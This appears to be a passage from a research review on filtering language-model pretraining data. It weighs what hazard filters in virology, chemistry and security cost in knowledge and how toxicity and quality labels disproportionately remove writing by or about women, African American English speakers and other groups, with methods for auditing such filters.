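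Other tasks gave similar results. The team had the models predict how mutations would affect a protein and compared their rankings with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on 31 viral experiments. As the models grew, the filtered and unfiltered versions improved by almost exactly the same amount on 186 non-viral experiments. When the models had to predict which parts of a folded protein touch, the two largest filtered models scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins. They may have benefited because more of their training was on such proteins, as Shilov's models did with history and geography.

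Broadening the filter increased its effect much less than it increased the amount of data deleted. In the models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest deleted about 42 times as much data and raised the loss by 0.161 nats, 1.6 times as much. The advantage of the broader filters grew with model size, though, and the team didn't test the narrower ones at 3 billion parameters. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

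Results from text are unlikely to be as clean. A protein database records which organism each sequence comes from, so few sequences are mislabeled. Each entry also holds a single protein, whereas a textbook can mix virology with many other subjects. The protein models also seem to have learned each family of viruses mainly from its own members, because when Maiwald and colleagues removed some families, performance on the others hardly changed. Models trained on Wikipedia, by contrast, learned some of their medicine from biology articles.

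The non-viral test used a random sample of non-viral proteins, and probably few of them closely resembled viral proteins. Its average could therefore easily hide a loss confined to these lookalikes. The broadest filter deleted such proteins on purpose, and they are this experiment's closest equivalent to harmless text that a label wrongly flags. A separate test on non-viral relatives of viral proteins would show whether the filter caused such a loss.

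### Chemistry and security

The evidence on chemistry is hard to separate from the evidence on biology. Chen and colleagues combined questions from the two subjects into one natural science score, and Shilov and colleagues averaged chemistry with medicine and earth science. Either score could look good despite a large loss in chemistry if the losses in the other subjects were small. Text about chemical weapons covers reagents, equipment and toxicology that also appear in the literature on medicines and pesticides, so a developer who filters it should test the model on organic synthesis and toxicology separately.

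Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran a direct experiment on security filtering in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. The training data could also include about 40 million tokens from each of four specialized fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The unfiltered model was trained on all four fields, and each filtered model on at most one.

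They expressed the results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.9 means the filtered model does as well as the unfiltered model did 90% of the way through training. On the general text, the filtered models averaged 0.99, so removing most or all of the special fields raised their loss there about as much as stopping training 1% early.

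This result shows that a developer can remove a field with a clear boundary without much harm to performance elsewhere, but a real security label wouldn't have such a boundary. Roland and colleagues labelled papers by where they came from, so the filter removed no general text by mistake. The score is also an average over web pages, code and papers from many sciences, so worse performance in network engineering or operating systems would be hard to see. And the filter removed research on both defending and attacking computers, so the experiment can't show whether a filter could remove one and keep the other.

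*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the downsides of hazard filters in biology, chemistry and security as an open question. One difficulty is that attackers and defenders read the same documents. A security advisory that helps administrators fix a flaw also shows attackers where to look. Companies pay testers to break into their systems, and those testers learn from manuals that would be equally useful to criminals. A label based on a document's content can't indicate which kind of reader will use the document.

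Another difficulty is that attacking software may depend more on general skill than on special documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies. Facts about a particular flaw are precise knowledge of this kind, but the ability to read a program and notice what could go wrong is not. A model could learn that ability from ordinary code, and defenders need it to repair flaws. If this is right, a broad security filter would deprive defenders of reference knowledge but do little to stop a capable attacker, who could supply the missing facts and still use the model's programming skill.

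The argument for trying a filter in security is that some text has little defensive use, such as ready-made malware or instructions for breaking into a specific product without permission. A narrow label might find this material with reasonable precision. To judge the label, a developer would need to test attack skills, such as writing a working exploit, separately from defence skills, such as repairing code or reading system logs. If both scores fell by the same amount, the filter would only have removed security knowledge in general.

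A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence about security, and even within one subject, a good result with one filter may not hold for another filter. Casper and colleagues note that filtering reduced hazardous biology knowledge in some experiments, but that researchers found it ineffective in gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released openly. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to work out why the results differ.

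### What small models and multiple-choice tests can detect

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and larger models would probably give somewhat different results. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed fields, while the gap on the general text stayed small. According to the team, small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works, which they can learn from other text. Larger models also learn facts specific to the subject, which they can't get elsewhere. Maiwald's team found the same trend for viral proteins.

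An over-inclusive label deletes near-domain text too, and much of what a model learns from that text is also specific to its subject, so the same reasoning suggests that near-domain losses will grow with model size. The small, steady loss on Roland's general text doesn't contradict this, because their label didn't delete any of that text by mistake. A developer who finds a small near-domain loss in a pair of small models should expect a larger one in the full model. Training pairs at three or four sizes would let the developer measure how fast the loss grows.

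A filter can only remove knowledge that the unfiltered model would have acquired, so a test on a weak model may also miss a cost that would be obvious in a strong one. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on WMDP and relied on loss instead. Chen's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on weapons questions. Even in *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored 43% on the WMDP-Bio questions with the choices shown, while other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on far more data, scored between 52% and 65%.

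The number of questions limits what a multiple-choice test can show. Suppose a near-domain test has 500 questions, and on 30% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is then

1.96 × √(0.30 / 500) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

If the unfiltered model scores 45%, which is 20 points above chance, a filter could remove almost a quarter of its measurable knowledge without producing a statistically significant result. The developer would need about 2,900 questions to bring the margin down to 2 points. That margin covers only random variation in which questions are on the test. To account for random variation in training as well, the developer has to train several pairs of models from different random starting points, which is practical only with small models.

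Multiple-choice scores can also stay high after a model has lost the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three other models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the choices without the questions. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868 for a harder multiple-choice version. Even on those, the models filtered in both phases scored between 34% and 37%, although they scored close to chance when they couldn't see the choices. A filtered model that has lost biology facts may likewise keep a respectable score by eliminating implausible answers, so near-domain tests should include versions with and without answer choices.

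The opposite error can also occur if a filter deletes so many exam-style documents that the model becomes worse at taking tests, which would look like a loss of knowledge. O'Brien's team checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder WMDP-Bio questions and the gap remained, so lack of practice didn't explain the gap. The same check would work just as well for a near-domain test.

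Loss on near-domain articles can also reveal differences that a few hundred questions would miss, because every token is a small test. But most tokens in a biology article are ordinary words, so a model could forget several important facts with hardly any change in the average loss. A few badly predicted tokens could also raise the average even if the model has lost little knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore looked at how loss was distributed over individual tokens, to check that the rise in biology loss was spread broadly.

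The experiments on text all measured loss or used questions with short answers, so they don't show whether a filtered model would be worse at helping a student plan a harmless experiment or explaining a diagnosis to a patient. Short-answer tests may also make filtering look more harmful than it is for people who give the model source documents. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions on hazardous biology well. A filtered model could probably use a virology textbook similarly, so a developer whose users mostly supply their own sources should run the near-domain tests both with and without the relevant text.

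## Checking whose writing a toxicity label removes

A test of biology or programming shows whether a model has lost knowledge of that subject. A toxicity label can cause another kind of loss by removing far more writing by or about some groups of people than others. The groups most at risk are often those the label is meant to protect, since text by and about the targets of abuse shares many words with the abuse.

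### How harmless writing comes to look abusive

Words that name a group are the simplest case. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a classifier's training data are abusive, and that the word "gay" appears in 5% of the abusive comments but only 1% of the others, because gay people receive a lot of abuse. Among 1,000 comments, 5 abusive and 9 harmless ones will contain the word, so a comment that contains it has a 5 in 14 (36%) chance of being abusive, compared with 10% for comments in general. A classifier that learns this pattern will give a higher toxicity score to any text with the word, even a harmless wedding announcement.

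Someone who reports what a stranger shouted at them may have to repeat a slur, and a blocklist will flag the report just as it would flag the insult itself. Members of some groups also use reclaimed slurs with each other in a friendly way, although the same words remain offensive from outsiders. A classifier given only the text usually can't identify who is speaking.

An ordinary phrase in one dialect can sound rude in another. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from African American English (AAE), a dialect that many, but not all, African Americans use. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

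Sap and colleagues traced part of the problem to the people who label the training data. They studied two collections of tweets, one of 25,000 and one of 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

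They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on AAE with those on white-aligned English, the dialect the model associates with white neighbourhoods.

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: flagged as offensive when it wasn't | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: flagged as abusive when it wasn't | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller collection: passed as harmless when it wasn't | 1.1% | 7.9% |
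| Larger collection: passed as harmless when it wasn't (including spam) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too much AAE and missed more of the abuse in white-aligned English. This did not show in overall accuracy for the smaller collection, which was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). Crowdworkers had marked most of the AAE tweets there as offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. If some of those labels were wrong, the true false-alarm rate for AAE was probably higher than 46.3%.

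The smaller collection isn't typical of Twitter, because its creators searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the same classifier on 56 million other tweets. On average, it gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a separate set of tweets from people who reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

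These comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, which the team acknowledged they had not tested. Their last experiment doesn't need this assumption, because it changed only what the annotators knew. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions. When given no information about dialect, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone. That fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white, but the result suggests that at least some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

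The bias extends beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

The blocklist of obscene words that C4's creators used came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, and was originally used to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist to see what the list had removed.

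The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (7.6%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law, religion or infant care.

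"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" used the same dialect model as Sap's experiments to assign each document to its most likely dialect. C4's blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category.

The 42% figure is less certain than it looks because the dialect model identifies AAE by its words, and some of those words are also on the blocklist, including a reclaimed slur. A pornographic page by someone who doesn't speak the dialect could therefore count as AAE because of the same word that got it deleted. The model was also trained on tweets, which are very different from web pages. The gap between 42% and 6.2% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but a developer repeating the test should also run it with the blocked words hidden from the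 dialect model.

The blocklist also didn't cause most of the scarcity of AAE in C4. AAE made up 0.07% of the final documents, and the removal rate implies a share of about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The rest of the shortage comes from what is on the web and from earlier filtering steps, such as a language detector that rejected pages with less than a 99% estimated probability of being in English.

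For text about groups, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns of identity terms and reported pointwise mutual information instead of removal rates. This measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Applied to filtering, it is:

PMI = log(removal rate of documents with the term / overall removal rate)

A PMI score of zero means that the filter removes documents containing the term at the average rate. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than terms for race or ethnicity. PMI is useful for ranking terms, but anyone deciding whether to use a filter should also see the removal rates, because doubling a rate of 0.1% is much less serious than doubling a rate of 20%.

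### How a small group disappears from the totals

The overall share of text that a filter removes gives almost no information about its effect on small groups. Suppose a group writes 1% of a corpus, and a filter removes 40% of its text and 5% of everyone else's. The overall share removed is 5.35%, barely more than the 5% it would be if the filter removed the group's text at the same rate as everyone else's.

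| | Before | Removed | After | Share of remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63% |
| Everyone else | 99.00 | 4.95 | 94.05 | 99.37% |
| Total | 100.00 | 5.35 | 94.65 | 100% |

The filter removed 5.35% of the corpus in total. If it had treated the group like everyone else, it would have removed 5%. A developer looking only at the total would see a difference of about a third of a percentage point, although the group's share of the corpus had fallen by 37%. In general, if g is the group's original share, r its removal rate and R the total removal rate:

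new share = g × (1 − r) / (1 − R)

Adding more text that has passed the same filter doesn't fix this. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, the group would have 10 billion before filtering and 6 billion after. If the developer then refilled the corpus to 1 trillion tokens with similar filtered text, the group would have 6.3 billion.

### What a model trained on filtered text loses

A lower share of the corpus matters mainly because it affects the trained model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. An earlier study had found that 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so we can estimate how much of C4 each filter removed.

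| Threshold | Documents kept | Documents removed for each one scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | about 25 |
| 0.1 | 57% | about 72 |
| 0.05 | 22% | about 130 |

Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities, so the strictest filter removed many documents that the classifier rated as more than 90% likely to be harmless. Training on the filtered data raised the model's loss to roughly that of a model with less than a third as many parameters trained on unfiltered data.

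Welbl and colleagues measured how much each filter raised the model's loss on text about different groups. They used Wikipedia sentences, which are unlikely to be abusive. Before filtering, the model had nearly the same loss on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The filter created or widened the gap in each case, so the gap can't simply reflect a bias that the model already had.

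The same pattern held for text by different groups. Before filtering, the loss was already 5.53 on AAE tweets, compared with 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, which makes perplexity about twice as high on the AAE tweets. Filtering then raised the loss more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets. The "unfiltered" model was trained on C4, from which the blocklist had already removed much of the AAE, so the experiment measures only the extra harm from a second filter.

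A large loss gap is good evidence of harm to a group, but a small gap doesn't rule out serious harm. Welbl and colleagues show this with a short calculation about filters on a model's output. Suppose such a filter lets a certain kind of text through only one time in 100. The text becomes at most 100 times less probable, so its total loss rises by at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Over 100 tokens, that is only 0.046 nats per token, even though the model now almost never produces such text. The calculation doesn't apply directly to training filters, but the team warns of a similar problem there.

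A developer should therefore also look at what the model writes. Welbl and colleagues gave their models the beginnings of AAE and white-aligned tweets and generated 25 continuations for each. For the model trained with the strictest filter, at least one continuation scored as toxic for 22% of the AAE prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters saw no such gap, giving the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

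In a separate test with general web prompts, 30.2% of the same model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". The same classifier had selected the training data and scored the continuations, so its mistakes made the filtered model look worse on the text it had flagged too often. A developer who responded by lowering the filtering threshold again would make the problem worse.

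### Detoxifying a model without filtering its corpus

Developers can also reduce abusive output after pretraining, but these methods also disadvantage minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of them on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first trains the model further on comments labelled as nontoxic. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. The third, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic one.

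Wang and colleagues cite Xu's experiment and Welbl's as evidence about detoxifying training data, but Xu's team never trained a model from scratch on a filtered corpus. Xu's results are better evidence about what toxicity labels can do in general than about how much harm a training filter causes.

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without GeDi's steering, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest steering settings it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues used AAE tweets paired with white-aligned equivalents, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

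They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations by the original and detoxified models. Detoxifying generally made the writing worse, especially when the prompt was in AAE, and the continuations tended to go off topic. Further training on nontoxic comments, the closest of the four methods to data filtering, reduced fluency the least. That is slightly encouraging for filtering, but GPT-2 had already learned AAE from its original corpus, whereas a model trained from scratch on a filtered corpus may never learn it.

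### Which named people the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared several filters on the same text in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They took five samples of about 100,000 web pages each from an August 2024 crawl and matched the names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample, and they counted how many each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

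| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality label based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
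| Quality label based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five toxicity filters had its highest removal rate for a group of women, though the differences are more convincing for some filters than for others. FastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. Perspective's rates are too close together to mean much, and its 0.11% rate for post-colonial women is only about six mentions per sample.

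The results for women partly reflect pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, but it wasn't among the most common for Western women in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. Comparing women and men within one occupation, such as politics, would show whether the filters still remove more text about women.

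The filters often flagged different sentences. FastText flagged 2,649 and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. About a quarter of the sentences flagged by either filter were flagged by both. Perspective flagged just 459, about 90% of which profanity-check also flagged. Two developers using different filters could therefore both say they had removed toxic text, even though they had removed mostly different sentences.

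The word lists also differed in what they matched. The most common matches for C4's list were mainly sexual words, though one was "dick", which is also a man's first name. Hatebase's most common matches included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to", which will appear in many harmless biographies.

The two quality labels removed far more sentences than the toxicity filters did and affected men more. They were also poor at finding abuse. The label based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the toxicity filters flagged.

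This study covers text about people prominent enough to be in a database, so it can't show whether a filter removes writing by ordinary members of a group. Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone else to test them.

### Filtering in several languages

Most of this evidence concerns American English, but developers filter other languages too. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including Chinese, Polish and Portuguese. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

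Removing a fixed 5% of the documents in each language prevents a badly calibrated classifier from deleting half of a language, but it removes that 5% even when fewer documents are toxic. If only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, the label's precision there can't exceed 20%, even with a perfect classifier. The quota also doesn't protect groups within a language, since a filter could remove 5% of Portuguese overall while removing 30% of the writing in one regional variety.

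The developers had few examples of toxic text, so they counted any text with a toxicity score above zero as harmful when training the classifiers. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexuality-related toxicity. A classifier trained on such data could easily learn to treat ordinary discussion of sex or gender as harmful. A developer would have to test for this error separately in each language, with speakers who know its dialects and which slurs its communities have reclaimed.

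### Auditing a label by group

The first step is to run the label on text by or about each group and compare removal rates. For dialect, *How AI Fails* (2025) sets out a simple design with 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, all with a dialect probability above 80%. A developer should add longer documents, because a web page is more likely than a tweet to contain a flagged word. Pairs of texts with the same meaning in two dialects also help, because any difference in removal then comes from the wording.

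Ten thousand texts per group are plenty for a broad filter but too few for one that removes very little. If the removal rates are 40% and 5%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1 percentage point. With rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the developer would be comparing 20 removals with 10, and the margin of error would be as large as the difference.

For text about groups, the developer can search for identity terms and report the removal rate for documents containing each one. The search should include majority terms such as "straight" and "white" for comparison. Searching for names like those in Stranisci and Hardmeier's database also finds text that mentions a person but not their identity.

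Removal rates are harder to measure for groups of authors, because web pages rarely identify who wrote them, and Dodge and colleagues consider guessing an author's identity infeasible and ethically questionable. A developer can instead use text from people who have reported their own background, or from sources whose authorship is clear, such as a community newspaper. Dialect is a poor substitute for authorship because many African Americans write in standard English. A filter that removes too much African American English (AAE) could still remove much of their writing at the normal rate, and a filter that removes no more AAE than other text could still remove their writing because of its subject.

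The next step is paired training. On each group's text, the developer measures how much the filter raised the loss, then compares that with the rise on a reference group's text:

extra loss = rise in loss on the group's text − rise in loss on the reference text

Suppose filtering the training data raises a model's loss from 5.50 to 5.80 nats on one dialect and from 4.80 to 4.95 on another. The increase is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 nats larger for the first dialect. Comparing only the filtered model's losses would wrongly attribute the whole 0.85-nat gap between the dialects to the filter, when 0.70 nats of it existed before filtering. The test text should be harmless, because the developer may want a higher loss on abusive text.

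Some developers also use toxicity classifiers as guardrails, which screen users' messages to a finished model and the model's replies. If the same classifier also filters the training data, it may remove a group's text from the corpus and then block that group's messages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) therefore audits pretraining filters and guardrails together.

### Checking whether the removed text was abusive

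A good filter could still remove more text about some groups than others, because some groups attract more abuse and more of the text about them may be abusive. Checking whether this explains unequal removal rates requires reading the removed documents. Dodge and colleagues read random samples of deleted C4 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Only 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

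This partly supports the reply, since most of the sampled documents were the kind that the blocklist's designers wanted to exclude. The share of clearly harmless documents was still substantial. With 50 documents for each word, the 95% intervals for that share run from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". The check also combined offensive and sexual text. Pornography and sex education may both contain listed words without abusing anyone, and a developer targeting abuse should count their removal as an error.

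The reply is harder to defend when the removal rates are very different. In the earlier example, one group loses 40% of its text while everyone else loses 5%. If 2% of everyone's writing is abusive and the filter catches 90% of it, the label's precision is 1.8/40, or 4.5%, on the group's text and 1.8/5, or 36%, on the rest. For the label to be equally precise on both, 16% of the group's writing would have to be abusive, eight times the rate for everyone else. Reading a few hundred flagged documents from each group would show whether the group's rate is anywhere near that high.

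The readers need to know the dialect and the community, given how much Sap's annotators changed their answers when they learned a little about the author. They should mark separately whether a document attacks someone, quotes or reports an attack, uses a reclaimed slur, or is sexual but not abusive. They should also record whether it was written by members of the group or about them, so that the developer can tell whether the label is removing racist rants about a group or its members' own conversations. Some disagreement is normal, since pairs of Sap's annotators agreed only 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone. The developer should therefore keep the individual ratings and check whether readers from the group judge the text differently.

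The sample should include documents that were not labeled toxic, because abuse can be polite and a blocklist will miss an insult that uses no listed word. If readers find many such insults among the kept documents and friendly conversation among the deleted ones, filtering on the label is removing the group's own writing while leaving in much of the abuse against it.

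## Checking whose writing a quality label removes

Mistakes are harder to define for a quality label than for a toxicity label. Readers can check whether a flagged document is abusive, but "low quality" often has no written definition. Instead, a classifier learns to distinguish ordinary web text from sources the developer has chosen as good, so the choice of sources largely determines whose writing stays in the corpus.

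### How chosen sources become a score

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. Their good examples were 240 million words, taken in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText. The other examples were 240 million words of web pages that nobody had selected. The classifier learns a weight for each word and each pair of adjacent words, then turns a document's weighted counts into a score between 0 and 1:

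score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is the count for the first word or pair, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A phrase that is common in news reports and rare elsewhere will raise the score of any document that contains it, even if the document is badly written.

The rebuilt classifier had an F1 of 90.4% on text it wasn't trained on. This measures only how well the classifier distinguishes the chosen sources from the rest of the web. Nobody had judged the unselected pages, and some of them are good, so the F1 doesn't measure what share of the low-scoring pages are bad.

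The chosen sources overrepresent some kinds of author. One percent of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, and the most common are large British and American news outlets. Reddit users, whose recommendations decided what went into the dataset, were 71% male in 2016. Wikipedia's editors are also mostly men, and fewer come from rural areas.

Newer filters use other sources. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers trained several of them. For FineWeb-Edu, a large open corpus of educational web pages, developers used Llama 3 70B to rate pages for educational content, then trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings. The language model's ratings replace the collection of good sources. The developers of DCLM, another open corpus, tested a classifier trained on OpenHermes, a set of mostly machine-written answers to instructions,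 and ELI5, a set of simple explanations from Reddit. This classifier probably gives high scores to text that looks like a helpful answer to a question.

### Which school newspapers scored well

To compare authors from different places, Gururangan's team needed many examples of the same kind of writing. They collected 910,000 articles that newspapers at 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019. They scored the articles with the rebuilt filter and matched 968 of the schools to data on each school and its surrounding area.

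Schools scored higher if they were larger or if the area was more urban, had more college graduates or had more expensive homes. Each effect was modest. The average score rose by about one percentage point with a doubling of home values, for example, or a fourfold increase in the number of students. But the effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and 60% of adults nearby have degrees, while another is in an entirely rural county and only 20% do. The first school also has four times as many students, and homes near it cost four times as much. The predicted gap between their scores, in percentage points, is

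6.9 (urban) + 2.4 (degrees) + 2.0 (home values) + 1.2 (school size) = 12.5

Together, the characteristics the team measured explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The role of wealth is uncertain, because home values stopped being significant when the team added either the students' race or the local Republican vote to the analysis. Adding the vote also removed the urban effect. Adults' education and school size remained significant in every version.

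Some of the gap probably comes from what the students wrote about. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. An interview with a student about to graduate scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject, so rural newspapers may have scored lower because they covered more school events and less national politics. The corpus would lose those students' writing either way, but a developer who knew the subject matter was the cause could fix the loss by keeping more local news.

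### Whether the score tracks accuracy or merit

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards to test whether the low-scoring articles were simply worse.

The first was accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. With this many articles, their test would normally detect a gap of about two percentage points between the two distributions, so any real difference is probably small. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

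The filter's scores for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question affected the scores far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning fiction and nonfiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

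These tests show that a high score is poor evidence that a text is accurate or well written, so a developer can't dismiss a gap between groups by assuming that the group with lower scores writes worse. Developers mainly want the filter to remove junk, such as computer code and copied privacy policies, and the tests did not measure how well it does that.

### Occupations and regions

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader range of writing than school newspapers. It studied 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. The researchers used these pages to identify the owner's interests, occupation and country where possible, then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it, six for quality and four for detecting language.

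For each classifier, the team simulated a mild filter that drops the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and a strict one that keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. If occupation made no difference, every percentage in this table would be close to 10%.

| Sources chosen as good | Often dropped by the mild filter | Often kept by the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | News correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
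| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | News correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
| Wikipedia articles | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The source of the good examples clearly affects which topics a filter favors. Software and games ranked high when the examples came from Reddit, and classical musicians ranked high when they came from Wikipedia. The filtering method also matters. One filter used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, and another measured each page's perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their rankings of 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

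Some of the removed pages were probably of little use for training. Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion and online shopping, and found that the low-scoring ones listed product names and specifications. The original pages were probably mostly pictures. A home inspector's site may likewise be little more than an advertisement.

This is only a partial explanation. Pages that used more of their occupation's vocabulary scored higher in occupations with high average scores, but the same or lower in occupations with low averages. A page full of quilting terms may therefore be no more likely to survive the filter than one that barely mentions quilting, and a model trained on the filtered corpus could miss practical knowledge along with the advertisements.

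Other results suggest that quality filters don't simply reward status. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored only slightly lower, and a country's economic output had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations'. For example, simple rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, covering things like length and repetition, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Topic usually had a stronger effect than the other characteristics, especially for the quality classifiers.

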